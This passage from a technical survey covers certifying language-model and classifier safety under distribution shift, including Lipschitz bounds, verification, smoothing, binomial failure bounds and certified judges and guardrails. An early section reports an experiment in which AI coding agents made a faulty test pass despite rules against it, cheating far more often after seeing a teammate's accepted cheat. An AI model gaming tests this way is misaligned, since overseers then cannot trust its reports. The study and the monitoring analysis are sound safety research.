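With v = 0.01 and κ = 0.5, the total shift never exceeds 0.02. With κ = 1.2, it can exceed a budget of 0.05 at the fourth step and reach about 1.9 by the twentieth. Testing a single step would show a shift of 0.01 in both cases.

Experiments with groups of agents show that context can sharply change a failure rate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get round the tests and told the agent to report any task it could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Vaid kept the models' weights and the rule against cheating the same throughout, but varied what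 the agents could see of one another's work.

Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. The table shows how often it cheated in different settings.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, in the first round of teamwork | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
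| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| In networks of 256 agents, no neighbour who cheated | 2% |
| In networks of 256 agents, at least one neighbour who cheated | 44% |

Vaid traced the 33 per cent to a single sentence in which the teams were told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

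Suppose a developer had tested this model working alone on 10,000 such problems and found a cheating rate of 7 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper bound of 8.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The bound would be correct for agents working alone, but the cheating rate among agents that see an accepted cheat would be more than ten times higher than the bound. A Lipschitz certificate would need ρL to be at least 0.90 to cover the change from an honest record to one with an accepted cheat, which would make it nearly vacuous.

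The agents also produced part of the shift themselves. In the networks, each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, and one planted agent always cheated. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. The share was 12 per cent after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

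Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to other work. The effect also varied between problems and models. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The harm from the same change of context therefore ranged from none to severe depending on the model, so a budget can't be judged safe or unsafe without measuring the model's sensitivity.

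### What would settle the question for a given system

When a change has a physical limit, as with a new scanner, enforcing a specification is enough to keep deployment data inside the set, provided that the labels stay the same when the inputs shift. The comparison with a bridge holds in this case because someone can check each scanner and reject any outside the tolerance.

If a developer has used the same model at many similar sites, it can use the losses recorded there instead of the budget. Suppose the model has run at 19 hospitals, and the next is exchangeable with them. The chance that the next hospital has a higher average loss than all 19 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore use the highest average loss so far as an upper bound for the next hospital with 95 per cent confidence, without measuring any distance between distributions. The argument fails if the next hospital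 is of a new kind, such as the first children's hospital.

For a single new deployment, the best evidence comes from a limited release in which people check a random sample of the results. These results come from Q, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly, even if the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. The bound holds only for the period of the release, so the developer needs a monitor to detect later changes.

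With interacting agents, the developer has to treat a whole run as one data point, including everything the agents write and read. Feedback between steps is then part of each sample rather than a distribution shift, but there are far fewer samples. Vaid ran 12 networks of 256 agents each. Even if all 12 had run under identical conditions, they would count as 12 independent observations, and Hoeffding's margin for the average cheating rate would be 0.35. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 600 networks.

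None of this evidence establishes whether deployment data fall inside the set when users choose inputs to make the model fail, because past users may not have found the worst input. The developer then needs a bound that holds for every input the system accepts, and this bound depends on how sharply the model's output can change when its input changes.

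## Whether a large network's sensitivity can be bounded

A Wasserstein certificate adds ρL, the radius times the model's Lipschitz constant, to the average loss on the sample, so even a tiny radius gives a useless bound if the model is very sensitive to its input. The Lipschitz constant of 2 in the scan example was an assumption. Researchers can now build large image classifiers with a constant of 1, but these are much less accurate than ordinary ones. For language models of competitive quality, the proven bounds are extremely large, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the distance between prompts.

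### Multiplying the layers' constants

A network is a chain of simple functions. If one function stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 4, the two together stretch them by at most 12. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how this product rule bounds a whole network. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and its Lipschitz constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU units have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

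Twenty layers of norm 2 give a sensitivity bound of 2^20, or about one million. With ρ = 0.001, the certificate adds about 1,049 to a loss that cannot exceed 1. The added term would fall to 0.1 only if the geometric mean of the norms were at most about 1.26.

The product can be far too large, because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose odd layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, while even layers do the opposite. Every layer has norm 2, but each consecutive pair cancels out, so the true constant of all twenty layers is 1. Finding the exact constant of a general network is computationally hard, and tighter upper bounds take more computation than multiplying the norms.

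A tighter bound also helps only if the network itself is insensitive, which ordinary training does not ensure. Brau and colleagues plot the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores, around one CIFAR-10 photograph. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the margin falls from 10.2 at the photograph to 0 within a distance of about 0.07.

### Networks built to have a constant of 1

Many researchers instead constrain every layer to have a constant of at most 1, for example by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths. The product of the constants is then at most 1 at any depth. Computing a certificate takes a single pass through the network. If the margin is M, no change to the input shorter than M/√2 can alter the predicted class. The √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. For the photograph above, the certified distance is 0.24 with a network of this kind.

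Such networks used to be small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion parameters by keeping the matrices orthogonal during training and replacing convolutions with shifts of the image. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and provably still would however the image is changed within a given distance. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, one model had an ordinary accuracy of 57.0 per cent and a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent at a distance of 36/255, or about 0.14. Another, trained for a distance of 1, had an ordinary accuracy of 41.0 per cent and a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent.

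Even a distance of 1 is small for an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a change of length 1, spread evenly, alters each by about 0.26 per cent of its range.

Larger models did better. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times wider raised certified accuracy at distance 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. More data also helps, but Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about five percentage points.

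The software that computes a certificate can also be wrong. The power method, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, it underestimates the norm and certifies too large a distance. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of one widely cited certifier in which a model was reported as robust on 98.42 per cent of handwritten digits, although attacks succeeded within the certified distance.

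### Propagating bounds through a network

Verification programs can also analyse an existing network near a particular input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main methods. The simplest, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each input value and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. It is fast, but it does not track how the units depend on one another.

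In their example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the second adds y₁ and y₂. Each y lies between −2 and 2, so the interval method bounds the sum between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Such errors can multiply as the network gets deeper.

A tighter method, CROWN, keeps upper and lower bounds that are linear functions of the original input, so its bounds are exact for this example. It has to approximate a ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative. If the input lies between −1 and 3, for instance, the unit's output never exceeds the line 0.75(x + 1). When these approximations are too loose to determine whether the network is robust, the program can split the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is positive and one where it is negative. With k such units there may be 2^k cases. Deciding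 whether a ReLU network is robust is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 26.8 gigabytes on one graphics processor to bound a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. Splitting the calculation between two processors halved the memory each needed, but it loosened the bounds for deeper networks, by as much as 792 for one with six layers. Splitting only the storage of the weights left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. They used this second approach to complete a proof for a residual network that classifies CIFAR-100 images.

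Researchers test neural network verification tools in a yearly competition. The 2025 round had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

These local results can feed into a distributional certificate. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and a verifier proves that moving any sample by at most t raises its loss by at most a. Moving a sample further raises its loss by at most 1. The adversary's total gain over a Wasserstein ball is then at most

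a + (1 − a)ρ/t.

With a = 0.02, t = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, this is 0.118. The developer doesn't need a global Lipschitz constant, but the verifier has to succeed on every sample.

### Why transformers are harder

Language models are transformers, which rely on attention. In attention, each token's output is a weighted average over the tokens, with weights that depend on products of the inputs. Because of these products, standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose three tokens are represented by the numbers 0, 10 and −10, and all the learned weights equal 1. A small change in the first token then changes its output by 67 times as much. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, the factor is about 6,667, and it grows without limit as they move further from zero.

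Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified the architecture to make a finite bound possible. In a standard transformer, each block adds its output to its input, which can double the bound even if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1. They used a weighted average of the two instead. They also scaled down the attention scores, removed layer normalization and limited the weight matrices' norms throughout training. To compute the bound, they first bounded the size of the internal vectors and then used those limits to bound each block in turn.

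This worked well on a small model trained on Shakespeare, which reached 60 per cent accuracy with a bound below 2. The table gives results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text, where accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10^110 | 36.5% |
| 10^264 | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary training) | 39.4% |

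With the third model, even a radius of 10^−200 would give a vacuous certificate. However, Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the bound is loose, so the true constant may be much smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. They also found that training can greatly reduce sensitivity in simpler networks. Two small image classifiers had the same 45 per cent accuracy, but one had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8, and the one with the lower bound withstood larger attacks.

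Some researchers doubt that a tight bound is compatible with a capable language model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that Lipschitz constraints prevent attention from switching sharply between tokens, which models must do to carry out algorithms. The Shakespeare result shows that a small bound doesn't have to hurt performance on an easy task, but the larger models lost nearly half their accuracy at a bound of 10.

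Bound propagation also has trouble with attention. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes this to the way attention multiplies inputs together and to the softmax function that turns scores into weights. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that existing guarantees for large language models cover things like filters around the model or samples of its behaviour, but none covers the worst case of the transformer's own computation.

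### Harms that either happen or do not

Many safety questions, such as whether the model gave instructions for a weapon, have a yes-or-no answer. The loss is then 1 in an unsafe region of inputs and 0 elsewhere. Like an error count, this loss has an infinite Lipschitz constant, even if the network's constant is 1.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which the loss jumps from 0 to 1 right next to the data. The worst-case loss is then 1 at any positive radius, however many samples there are.

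A gap between the data and the unsafe region makes a useful bound possible. Suppose every sample lies at distance s from the nearest unsafe point. To make a share m of the probability unsafe, the adversary must move it at least s, at a cost of at least ms. The budget is ρ, so m is at most ρ/s. The adversary can achieve this by moving exactly that share to the nearest unsafe points and leaving the rest alone. The worst-case probability of harm is therefore

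min(1, ρ/s).

With ρ = 0.05 and s = 0.5, the worst case is 10 per cent, which matches Chu's bound for the same gap. To certify a rate of one in a million with the same gap, the developer would need a radius of 0.0000005, which allows for almost no sampling error or distribution shift.

If the distances differ, the adversary moves the nearest samples first. Suppose 10 per cent of the samples are 0.1 from the unsafe region and the rest are 0.5 away. Moving the near ones uses 0.01 of the budget, and the remaining 0.04 is enough to move another 8 per cent, for a total of 18 per cent.

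A network's certified distances are lower bounds on s, so they can be used in the same way. If a share c of images is certified at distance r, accuracy on any distribution within ρ of the test images is at least c − ρ/r, provided labels do not change. The LipNeXt model certified on 41.2 per cent of images at distance 0.14 has a guaranteed accuracy of about 34 per cent when ρ is 0.01, but only 6 per cent when ρ is 0.05.

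The rule is pessimistic because the adversary can use the whole budget on a few inputs. Under W₂, the worst-case probability of harm is (ρ/s)², which is 1 per cent in the first example. If the shift cannot move any input by more than 0.05, and every sample is 0.5 from the nearest harmful input, the probability of harm is 0. This stricter limit suits a scanner with a known tolerance, but not attackers, who can replace a few inputs entirely.

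### Putting a price on the adversary's moves

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid the network's Lipschitz constant by fixing the adversary's price per unit of squared distance, the λ of the dual problem, at a chosen value γ. For each data point x, they compute

φ_γ(θ, x) = max over x′ of [ ℓ(θ, x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖² ].

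If the model is fitted on these values instead of the ordinary loss, it learns to withstand moves that are worth their price. Their certificate states that, with high probability, every distribution R within W₂ distance ρ of P satisfies

E_R[ℓ(θ, x)] ≤ γρ² + E_{P_n}[φ_γ(θ, x)] + ε_n,

where ε_n covers sampling error. It holds for all models, radii and prices at once.

Suppose that near every sample the loss has a slope of 2 in the steepest direction and a curvature of 10. With γ = 20, the adversary gains most by moving each point a distance of 2/(2 × 20 − 10) ≈ 0.067. At that radius the certificate adds about 0.16 to the average loss, which equals the increase the adversary can achieve.

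If the penalty γ is large enough that 2γ exceeds H, the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient, then the expression in brackets has a single peak, which simple hill-climbing can find. But H is also hard to bound for a deep network. It is infinite for ReLU networks, so Sinha and colleagues used smooth activation functions. If hill-climbing misses the peak, the computed value of φ_γ is too low and the certificate may be false.

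In their main experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained a small network on the MNIST digits. The network kept at least 99 per cent accuracy and resisted small attacks better than the alternatives, but it did worse against large ones. Its certificate was close to the measured worst case near the radius used in training. However, the plot omitted ε_n, and the condition for a single peak held for only 98 per cent of training images. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that ε_n may be too large for security-critical uses.

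A separate test sample would remove that last problem. Once the model and γ are fixed, φ_γ is a fixed function with values between 0 and 1 if the losses are in that range, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 10,000 fresh samples, a margin of 0.012 replaces ε_n at 95 per cent confidence. The remaining obstacle is proving that the computed maxima are correct.

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, approached larger networks differently. For small ρ, an adversary can raise the average loss by about ρ times an average of the gradient's size. They used this approximation, which also underlies Gao's penalty, to design attacks that move each image by a different amount. Under W₂, if half the images have a gradient of length 1 and half of length 3, the attack moves the second half three times as far. This raises the average loss by about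 2.24ρ, compared with 2ρ for moving every image equally. They tested such attacks on published CIFAR-10 networks that had been trained to resist ordinary attacks.

A certificate needs an upper bound on how bad the worst case can be, and an attack gives only a lower bound. Bai and colleagues also derive bounds on accuracy, but these are exact only in the limit as ρ approaches 0, and the size of their error at any particular radius is unknown. To extend the bounds to new data, they rely on Fournier and Guillin's result, so the slow convergence rate in high dimensions applies again. They left training methods to later work, and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) addresses them.

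### Adding noise to the input

Randomized smoothing works for any network, including one with an infinite Lipschitz constant. The developer adds random noise to each input before the model processes it. Two nearby inputs then produce overlapping distributions of noisy inputs, so the model's average behavior must be similar on both.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, turn this into a Wasserstein certificate. For normal noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the total variation between the clouds around x and x′ is erf(‖x − x′‖/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. A yes-or-no harm rate can differ between the two inputs by at most this amount. Because the function flattens out as distance grows, averaging over the transport plan gives, for every Q within ρ of P,

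harm rate under Q ≤ harm rate under P + erf(ρ/(2√2σ)).

For small ρ, the added term is about 0.4ρ/σ, which does not depend on the network's depth or the number of pixels. With σ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.001, it is 0.0016, compared with 1,049 from the product of twenty layer norms. With ρ = 0.05, it is 0.08.

In return, the model has to work on noisy inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves it by about 14, hundreds of times the radius of 0.05. The harm rate under P is also the noisy system's, which may be higher than the original model's.

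Kumar and colleagues reduce this problem by adding noise only to the property they expect to change. For colour shifts, they randomly rescale the red, green and blue channels. Doubling every red value changes many pixels but only one of the three scaling factors. With 100,000 samples, computing a certificate at 99.9 per cent confidence took about 25 seconds. A version that kept one randomly chosen colour channel had a certified accuracy of 87.1 per cent for colour shifts of any size. These certificates do not cover other kinds of change, and Kumar and colleagues note that fixed distance measures like theirs may not suit shifts such as changes in weather or user preferences.

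For rare harms, the added term is still too large. If the harm rate under P is one in a million, a shift of 0.05 with σ = 0.25 raises the bound to 8 per cent. Limiting how far each input can move gives a much tighter bound. Brau and colleagues describe a theorem which implies that if an input has a one-in-a-million chance of harm under noise, any point within 0.05 of it has a chance of at most 2.6 in a million. But confirming such a small chance takes millions of noisy trials for a single input.

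### Choosing a distance between prompts

Prompts, unlike pixels, have no natural measure of a small change. One option is edit distance, the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one prompt into another. By this measure, "How do I treat a poisoning?" and "How do I cause a poisoning?" are only 1 apart, although their meanings are opposite. Two paraphrases of the same request may be 15 apart.

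Edit distance also makes the ρ/s rule very restrictive. If every sampled prompt is one word away from a prompt that causes harm, s is 1 and the worst-case harm rate is ρ. A radius of 0.05 allows one word to change in 5 per cent of prompts. If different users write entirely different 20-word prompts, the shift can be close to 20, and the bound is vacuous unless every sampled prompt is more than 20 words away from any prompt that causes harm.

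Another option is to measure the distance between the vectors a language model computes for the prompts. This could place paraphrases close together, but it may do the same for a request and its opposite. It also makes the certificate depend on a second network. A distance that reliably kept harmful requests far from harmless ones would already solve much of the problem of recognising harmful requests.

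A safe model should respond very differently to the two questions about poisoning, answering the first and refusing the second. The harm is then 0 for both, but only because the output changes sharply. A certificate that multiplies the model's sensitivity by that of the loss, like that of Gokavarapu and colleagues, cannot account for how this change prevents harm.

Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher that bounds each layer's sensitivity in edit distance and certifies how many edits can be made without changing a prediction. Smoothing can also be adapted to text by blanking each word with probability q. Two prompts that differ in one word become identical whenever that word is blanked, so their harm rates can differ by at most 1 − q. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.05, the developer would have to blank 95 per cent of the words, leaving little of the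 prompt for the model to use.

A developer also cannot try every nearby prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt has about five million variants that differ in one token, which is feasible to check, but about 10^13 that differ in two.

### Results that would change the assessment

The most direct advance would be a language model of competitive quality with a small proven bound on its Lipschitz constant. On Newhouse and colleagues' benchmark, that would mean about 39 per cent accuracy with a bound near 100 instead of 10^264. A radius of 0.001 would then add only 0.1 to a loss that changes no faster than the model's output. Such a bound could come from a new architecture or from a much tighter analysis of the existing one. But if the model's outputs differed enormously on a pair of nearby inputs, that would prove its constant is large, and no tighter analysis could give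 it a small bound.

For text, the bound would also have to use a distance in which real changes in prompts are small and harmful prompts are far from ordinary ones. A developer could test both conditions on past data by measuring how far prompts moved from one month to the next and how far ordinary prompts lay from known attacks. If the first distance were a thousandth of the second, the ρ/s rule would limit harm to about one in 1,000, provided no undiscovered attack lay closer.

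## Certificates for language models and their use in safety arguments

A developer who cannot bound a language model's sensitivity can still bound how often it fails. The developer defines a failure, such as giving working instructions for a weapon, draws prompts at random from a distribution P, and counts the failures among the responses. The resulting bound does not require an ambiguity set, a distance between prompts or a Lipschitz constant. But it holds only for P, and extending it to other distributions can make it depend on the dimension of text.

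### Counting failures

Let p be the probability that a random prompt and the model's response to it produce a failure. In n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to η gives the upper limit

p = 1 − η^(1/n).

For n = 3,000 and η = 0.05, the limit is just under 0.001 with no failures, 0.0016 with one, and 0.0057 with ten.

The limit on the failure probability p does not depend on the input's dimension, because each trial gives a single result, failure or no failure. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution, which depends only on p and the number of trials n, so the limit is the same whether prompts have ten tokens or 100,000. For rare failures, it is much tighter than the limit from Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin at n = 3,000 is 0.022. The trials must be independent and the model fixed, so for an agent that changes its own inputs,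 a whole run counts as one trial.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the binomial bound to a single prompt, where the only randomness is in the model's choice of words. Even a small failure rate on one prompt matters, because a user can send the prompt repeatedly. At a rate of 0.001 per response, 1,000 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one failure.

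They also compute lower bounds, which can refute a claim that a model is safe. Their program searches the tree of possible responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones it finds, which gives a sum that cannot exceed the true failure rate. To find harmful responses faster, the program steers the search along a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates harmful from harmless responses. It computes the probabilities from the unaltered model, so a badly chosen direction can weaken the bound but not invalidate it. Both kinds of bound depend on a classifier or a person to recognise harmful responses correctly.

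Deployment usually involves far more prompts than testing. If a model is tested on a million prompts without a failure, the binomial upper limit on its failure rate is three in a million, which would allow 30,000 failures in a deployment of ten billion prompts.

Extrapolation is one way to go beyond the limit. A method by Jones and colleagues gives each test prompt a risk score, such as the probability of a harmful response, even if no harmful response occurs. It fits a straight line to the highest scores, plotted on a suitable scale, and extends the line to forecast the highest score in deployment. The forecast can be far too low if deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. The score was the probability that the response starts with an offensive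 word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven language models. They then fine-tuned models to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced its squared error about sixtyfold in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. The forecast still comes with no stated probability of being right.

### Allowing for shift with probability ratios

Suppose that the deployment distribution Q makes no prompt more than 100 times as likely as P does. Then Q gives the whole set of failures at most 100 times the probability that P gives it. With a limit of 0.001 under P, the failure rate under Q is at most 0.1. (If responses are random, the same argument applies to pairs of prompts and responses, because the model's response probabilities are the same in testing and deployment.)

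A developer might instead limit the KL divergence of Q from P, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over Q and so tolerates a few very large ratios. Sorting the outcomes into failures and non-failures can't increase the divergence. If the failure rates are p under P and q under Q, it follows that

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

With p = 0.001 and a divergence of at most 0.5 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), q can be at most about 0.13. An adversary can reach this value by raising the probability of every failure by one factor and lowering that of everything else by another, so the bound can't be tightened without more information. This is DRO with a KL ball around P itself, which, unlike a KL ball around P_n, allows for failures that never appeared in the sample.

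More testing lowers the limit on the failure rate under Q far more when the likelihood ratio is bounded than when the KL divergence is. Three million trials without a failure lower the limit under P to one in a million. If no prompt becomes more than 100 times as likely, the limit under Q then falls from 0.1 to 0.0001. If the divergence is at most 0.5 nats, it falls only from 0.13 to 0.05. A modest KL divergence therefore does not ensure that disasters stay rare, because Q can make them far more likely while adding little to the divergence.

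### How the dimension returns

A prompt is a sequence of tokens. The KL divergence between two distributions of prompts is the sum, over all positions, of the average divergence between their distributions of the next token given the tokens before it. Suppose each token contributes 0.01 nats, about the divergence when an even choice between two words becomes 57 to 43. Over 1,000 tokens, the total is 10 nats.

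The bound becomes vacuous when the divergence reaches ln(1/p), because Q can then put all its probability on failures. For p = 0.001, this happens at 6.9 nats, or after 691 tokens if the shift is 0.01 nats per token. For the bound to be useful at 10 nats (1,000 tokens), the developer would need an upper limit on p well below e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. Each further 100 tokens would divide the required limit by e.

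The ratio of a prompt's probability under Q to its probability under P is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each token is 1 per cent more likely under Q, the ratio for the whole prompt passes 100 after 463 tokens and reaches about 21,000 after 1,000. The sampling error doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, but the allowance for shift grows with it.

A bound on the failure rate can stay tight for long prompts if only the mix of topics changes. Suppose medical questions rise from 10 to 12 per cent of prompts, while the distribution of prompts within the medical and non-medical groups stays the same. No prompt, however long, becomes more than 1.2 times as likely, so a failure rate of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.0012. The developer has to know that the distribution within each group hasn't changed, and counting the prompts in each group can't show that.

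Ratios are also hard to estimate. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) addresses this problem in power grids, where a fast model predicts which equipment failures would overload the network. In principle, one can correct the model's certificate by weighting past cases by the ratio of their deployment probability to their historical probability. But the grid's controller influences the operating conditions, so the ratio is unknown, and the paper instead recalibrates on a fresh sample from the current conditions. For language models, P may also assign zero probability to a new attack technique or a newly released tool's output, which makes the ratio infinite.

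### Certifying a judge

Checking millions of responses by hand is expensive, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error rate of such a judge without setting aside any labelled data. PAC-Bayes bounds account for the model having been chosen using the data by including a larger penalty for more complicated models.

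One can see how this works by writing each possible judge as a string of bits, with no string forming the start of another. A judge with a b-bit description gets a share 2^(−b) of the permitted error probability η. The shares add up to at most 1, so bounds for all the judges hold together with probability at least 1 − η. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin is

√((b ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / (2n)).

The pretrained judge is fixed in advance, so only the changes made in fine-tuning need a description. Lamb and colleagues compress these changes to as few as 80 bits for a model with eight billion parameters. The code that states the description's length brings the total, b, to 91 bits. The margin is then 0.20 for 792 examples and 0.01 for 300,567.

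They use a tighter bound than Hoeffding's and test five judges on four collections of labelled prompts and responses. The table gives the range of results across the five judges for their most compressed method.

| Collection | Labelled examples | Error rate on test data | Certified bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
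| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, gave lower error rates, but its certificates were vacuous on every collection. On BeaverTails its descriptions took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, or more than two bits for every labelled example. A separate validation set avoids the penalty for long descriptions. Holding out about 10 per cent of the two smallest collections, or 1 per cent of Aegis, was enough to make a validation bound tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound. The main benefit of PAC-Bayes is therefore that developers with few labels can train on all of them.

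The certificate can cover jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, if they come from the certified distribution. Egida consists of such attempts. But Lamb and colleagues exclude from the certificate any change to the distribution of prompts, the model that writes the responses, its system prompt or the way it selects words. After such a change, the developer needs a new labelled sample.

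A bound on the judge's error rate also doesn't guarantee that the judge catches most harmful responses. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that calls everything safe is wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time. The rate of harmful responses is at most the rate of flagged responses plus the judge's error rate. If a certified judge flags none of 3,000 responses, the rate of flagged responses is at most about 0.001. Adding the best error bound in the table, 0.169, gives 0.17, almost all of which comes from possible mistakes by the judge. To tighten this bound, the developer needs evidence about the share of harmful responses that the judge detects, which requires a sample of harmful responses.

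### Certifying a guardrail

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails that act only when a confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise defer, for instance by handing the case to a person. The paper certifies a threshold if the exact binomial upper limit on the error rate among accepted cases is below a target.

Their main concern is how often a safe system can get a certificate. Suppose the target error rate is 10 per cent, the true rate is 5 per cent and the permitted error probability is 0.05. The developer needs 179 accepted examples for an 80 per cent chance of certification. If fifty groups of users or tools each need a certificate, and all fifty must be valid together, the number rises to 450 per group. If the true error rate in that case is 9 per cent instead of 5, the number rises to 13,407 per group, because 9 per cent is harder to distinguish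 from the 10 per cent target.

In one experiment, a language model with 14 billion parameters chose single calls to software tools. The certified system could accept all of the calls when at least 70 per cent had to be correct, 79 per cent when at least 80 per cent had to be, and 17 per cent when at least 90 per cent had to be. Requiring a separate certificate for each of four groups of calls reduced the share accepted at the 90 per cent target to 9 per cent. The experiment doesn't cover agents that make a series of calls.

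Priye and colleagues also tested the effect of a shift on models that sort users' requests by intent, raising the share of requests outside the system's scope to 30 per cent. Under the old threshold, only 75.3 per cent of accepted answers were correct. Reweighting the calibration data with the exact probability ratios restored this to 93.5 per cent, but the system accepted only 45.5 per cent of requests. With estimated ratios, it accepted 68.7 per cent of requests, and 86.7 per cent of the accepted answers were correct.

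Reweighting failed when the requests stayed the same but some confident correct answers became errors. The ratios between old and new request probabilities were then all 1, so they contained no information about the change. Fresh labels repaired a shift of 5 per cent, but only about half of all requests were then accepted. At 10 per cent, no repetition of the experiment produced a certificate. A monitor detected a shift of 2.5 per cent within 2,000 checks only 11.3 per cent of the time.

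### Certifying against harmless rewording

Some certificates cover a specified random change to each prompt. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) deals with typing errors, invisible characters and layout changes that leave the meaning intact. Its certificates apply to classification tasks in which the first token of the response gives the answer.

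Rewording a prompt can lower the average margin between the correct answer's score and its rivals', and it also scatters the margin around that average. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity has at most a 10 per cent chance of lying √10 ≈ 3.2 or more standard deviations from its mean. So if the original margin exceeds the average fall by more than 3.2 standard deviations of the reworded margin, at most 10 per cent of the reworded prompts can get a wrong answer. This calculation uses neither the Lipschitz constant nor the number of tokens.

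Zhou and colleagues tried this on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. For changes of layout, they certified between 7.9 and 9.4 per cent of prompts on average. Subtracting an estimate of the average change that rewording causes in the scores raised this to between 17.4 and 55.7 per cent, but usually reduced accuracy somewhat on the original prompts. The certificates do not cover deliberate attacks, and most of the evidence comes from first-token answers. A certificate for typing errors also does not apply if users start asking different questions.

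A paper can describe a threshold as certified without bounding the error rate. In *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) let a model answer only when a score exceeds a threshold. The score measures how much more probable the answer's words are under the model than under a simple baseline. They report that the model could answer 77.0 per cent of questions at an error rate of 2 per cent. But they calculate the threshold from the average score, without using the 2 per cent target or the correctness of any calibration answer, so it would be the same if every calibration answer had been wrong. The 2 per cent error rate is therefore an experimental result that their theorem about the average score doesn't guarantee.

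### Training language models with DRO

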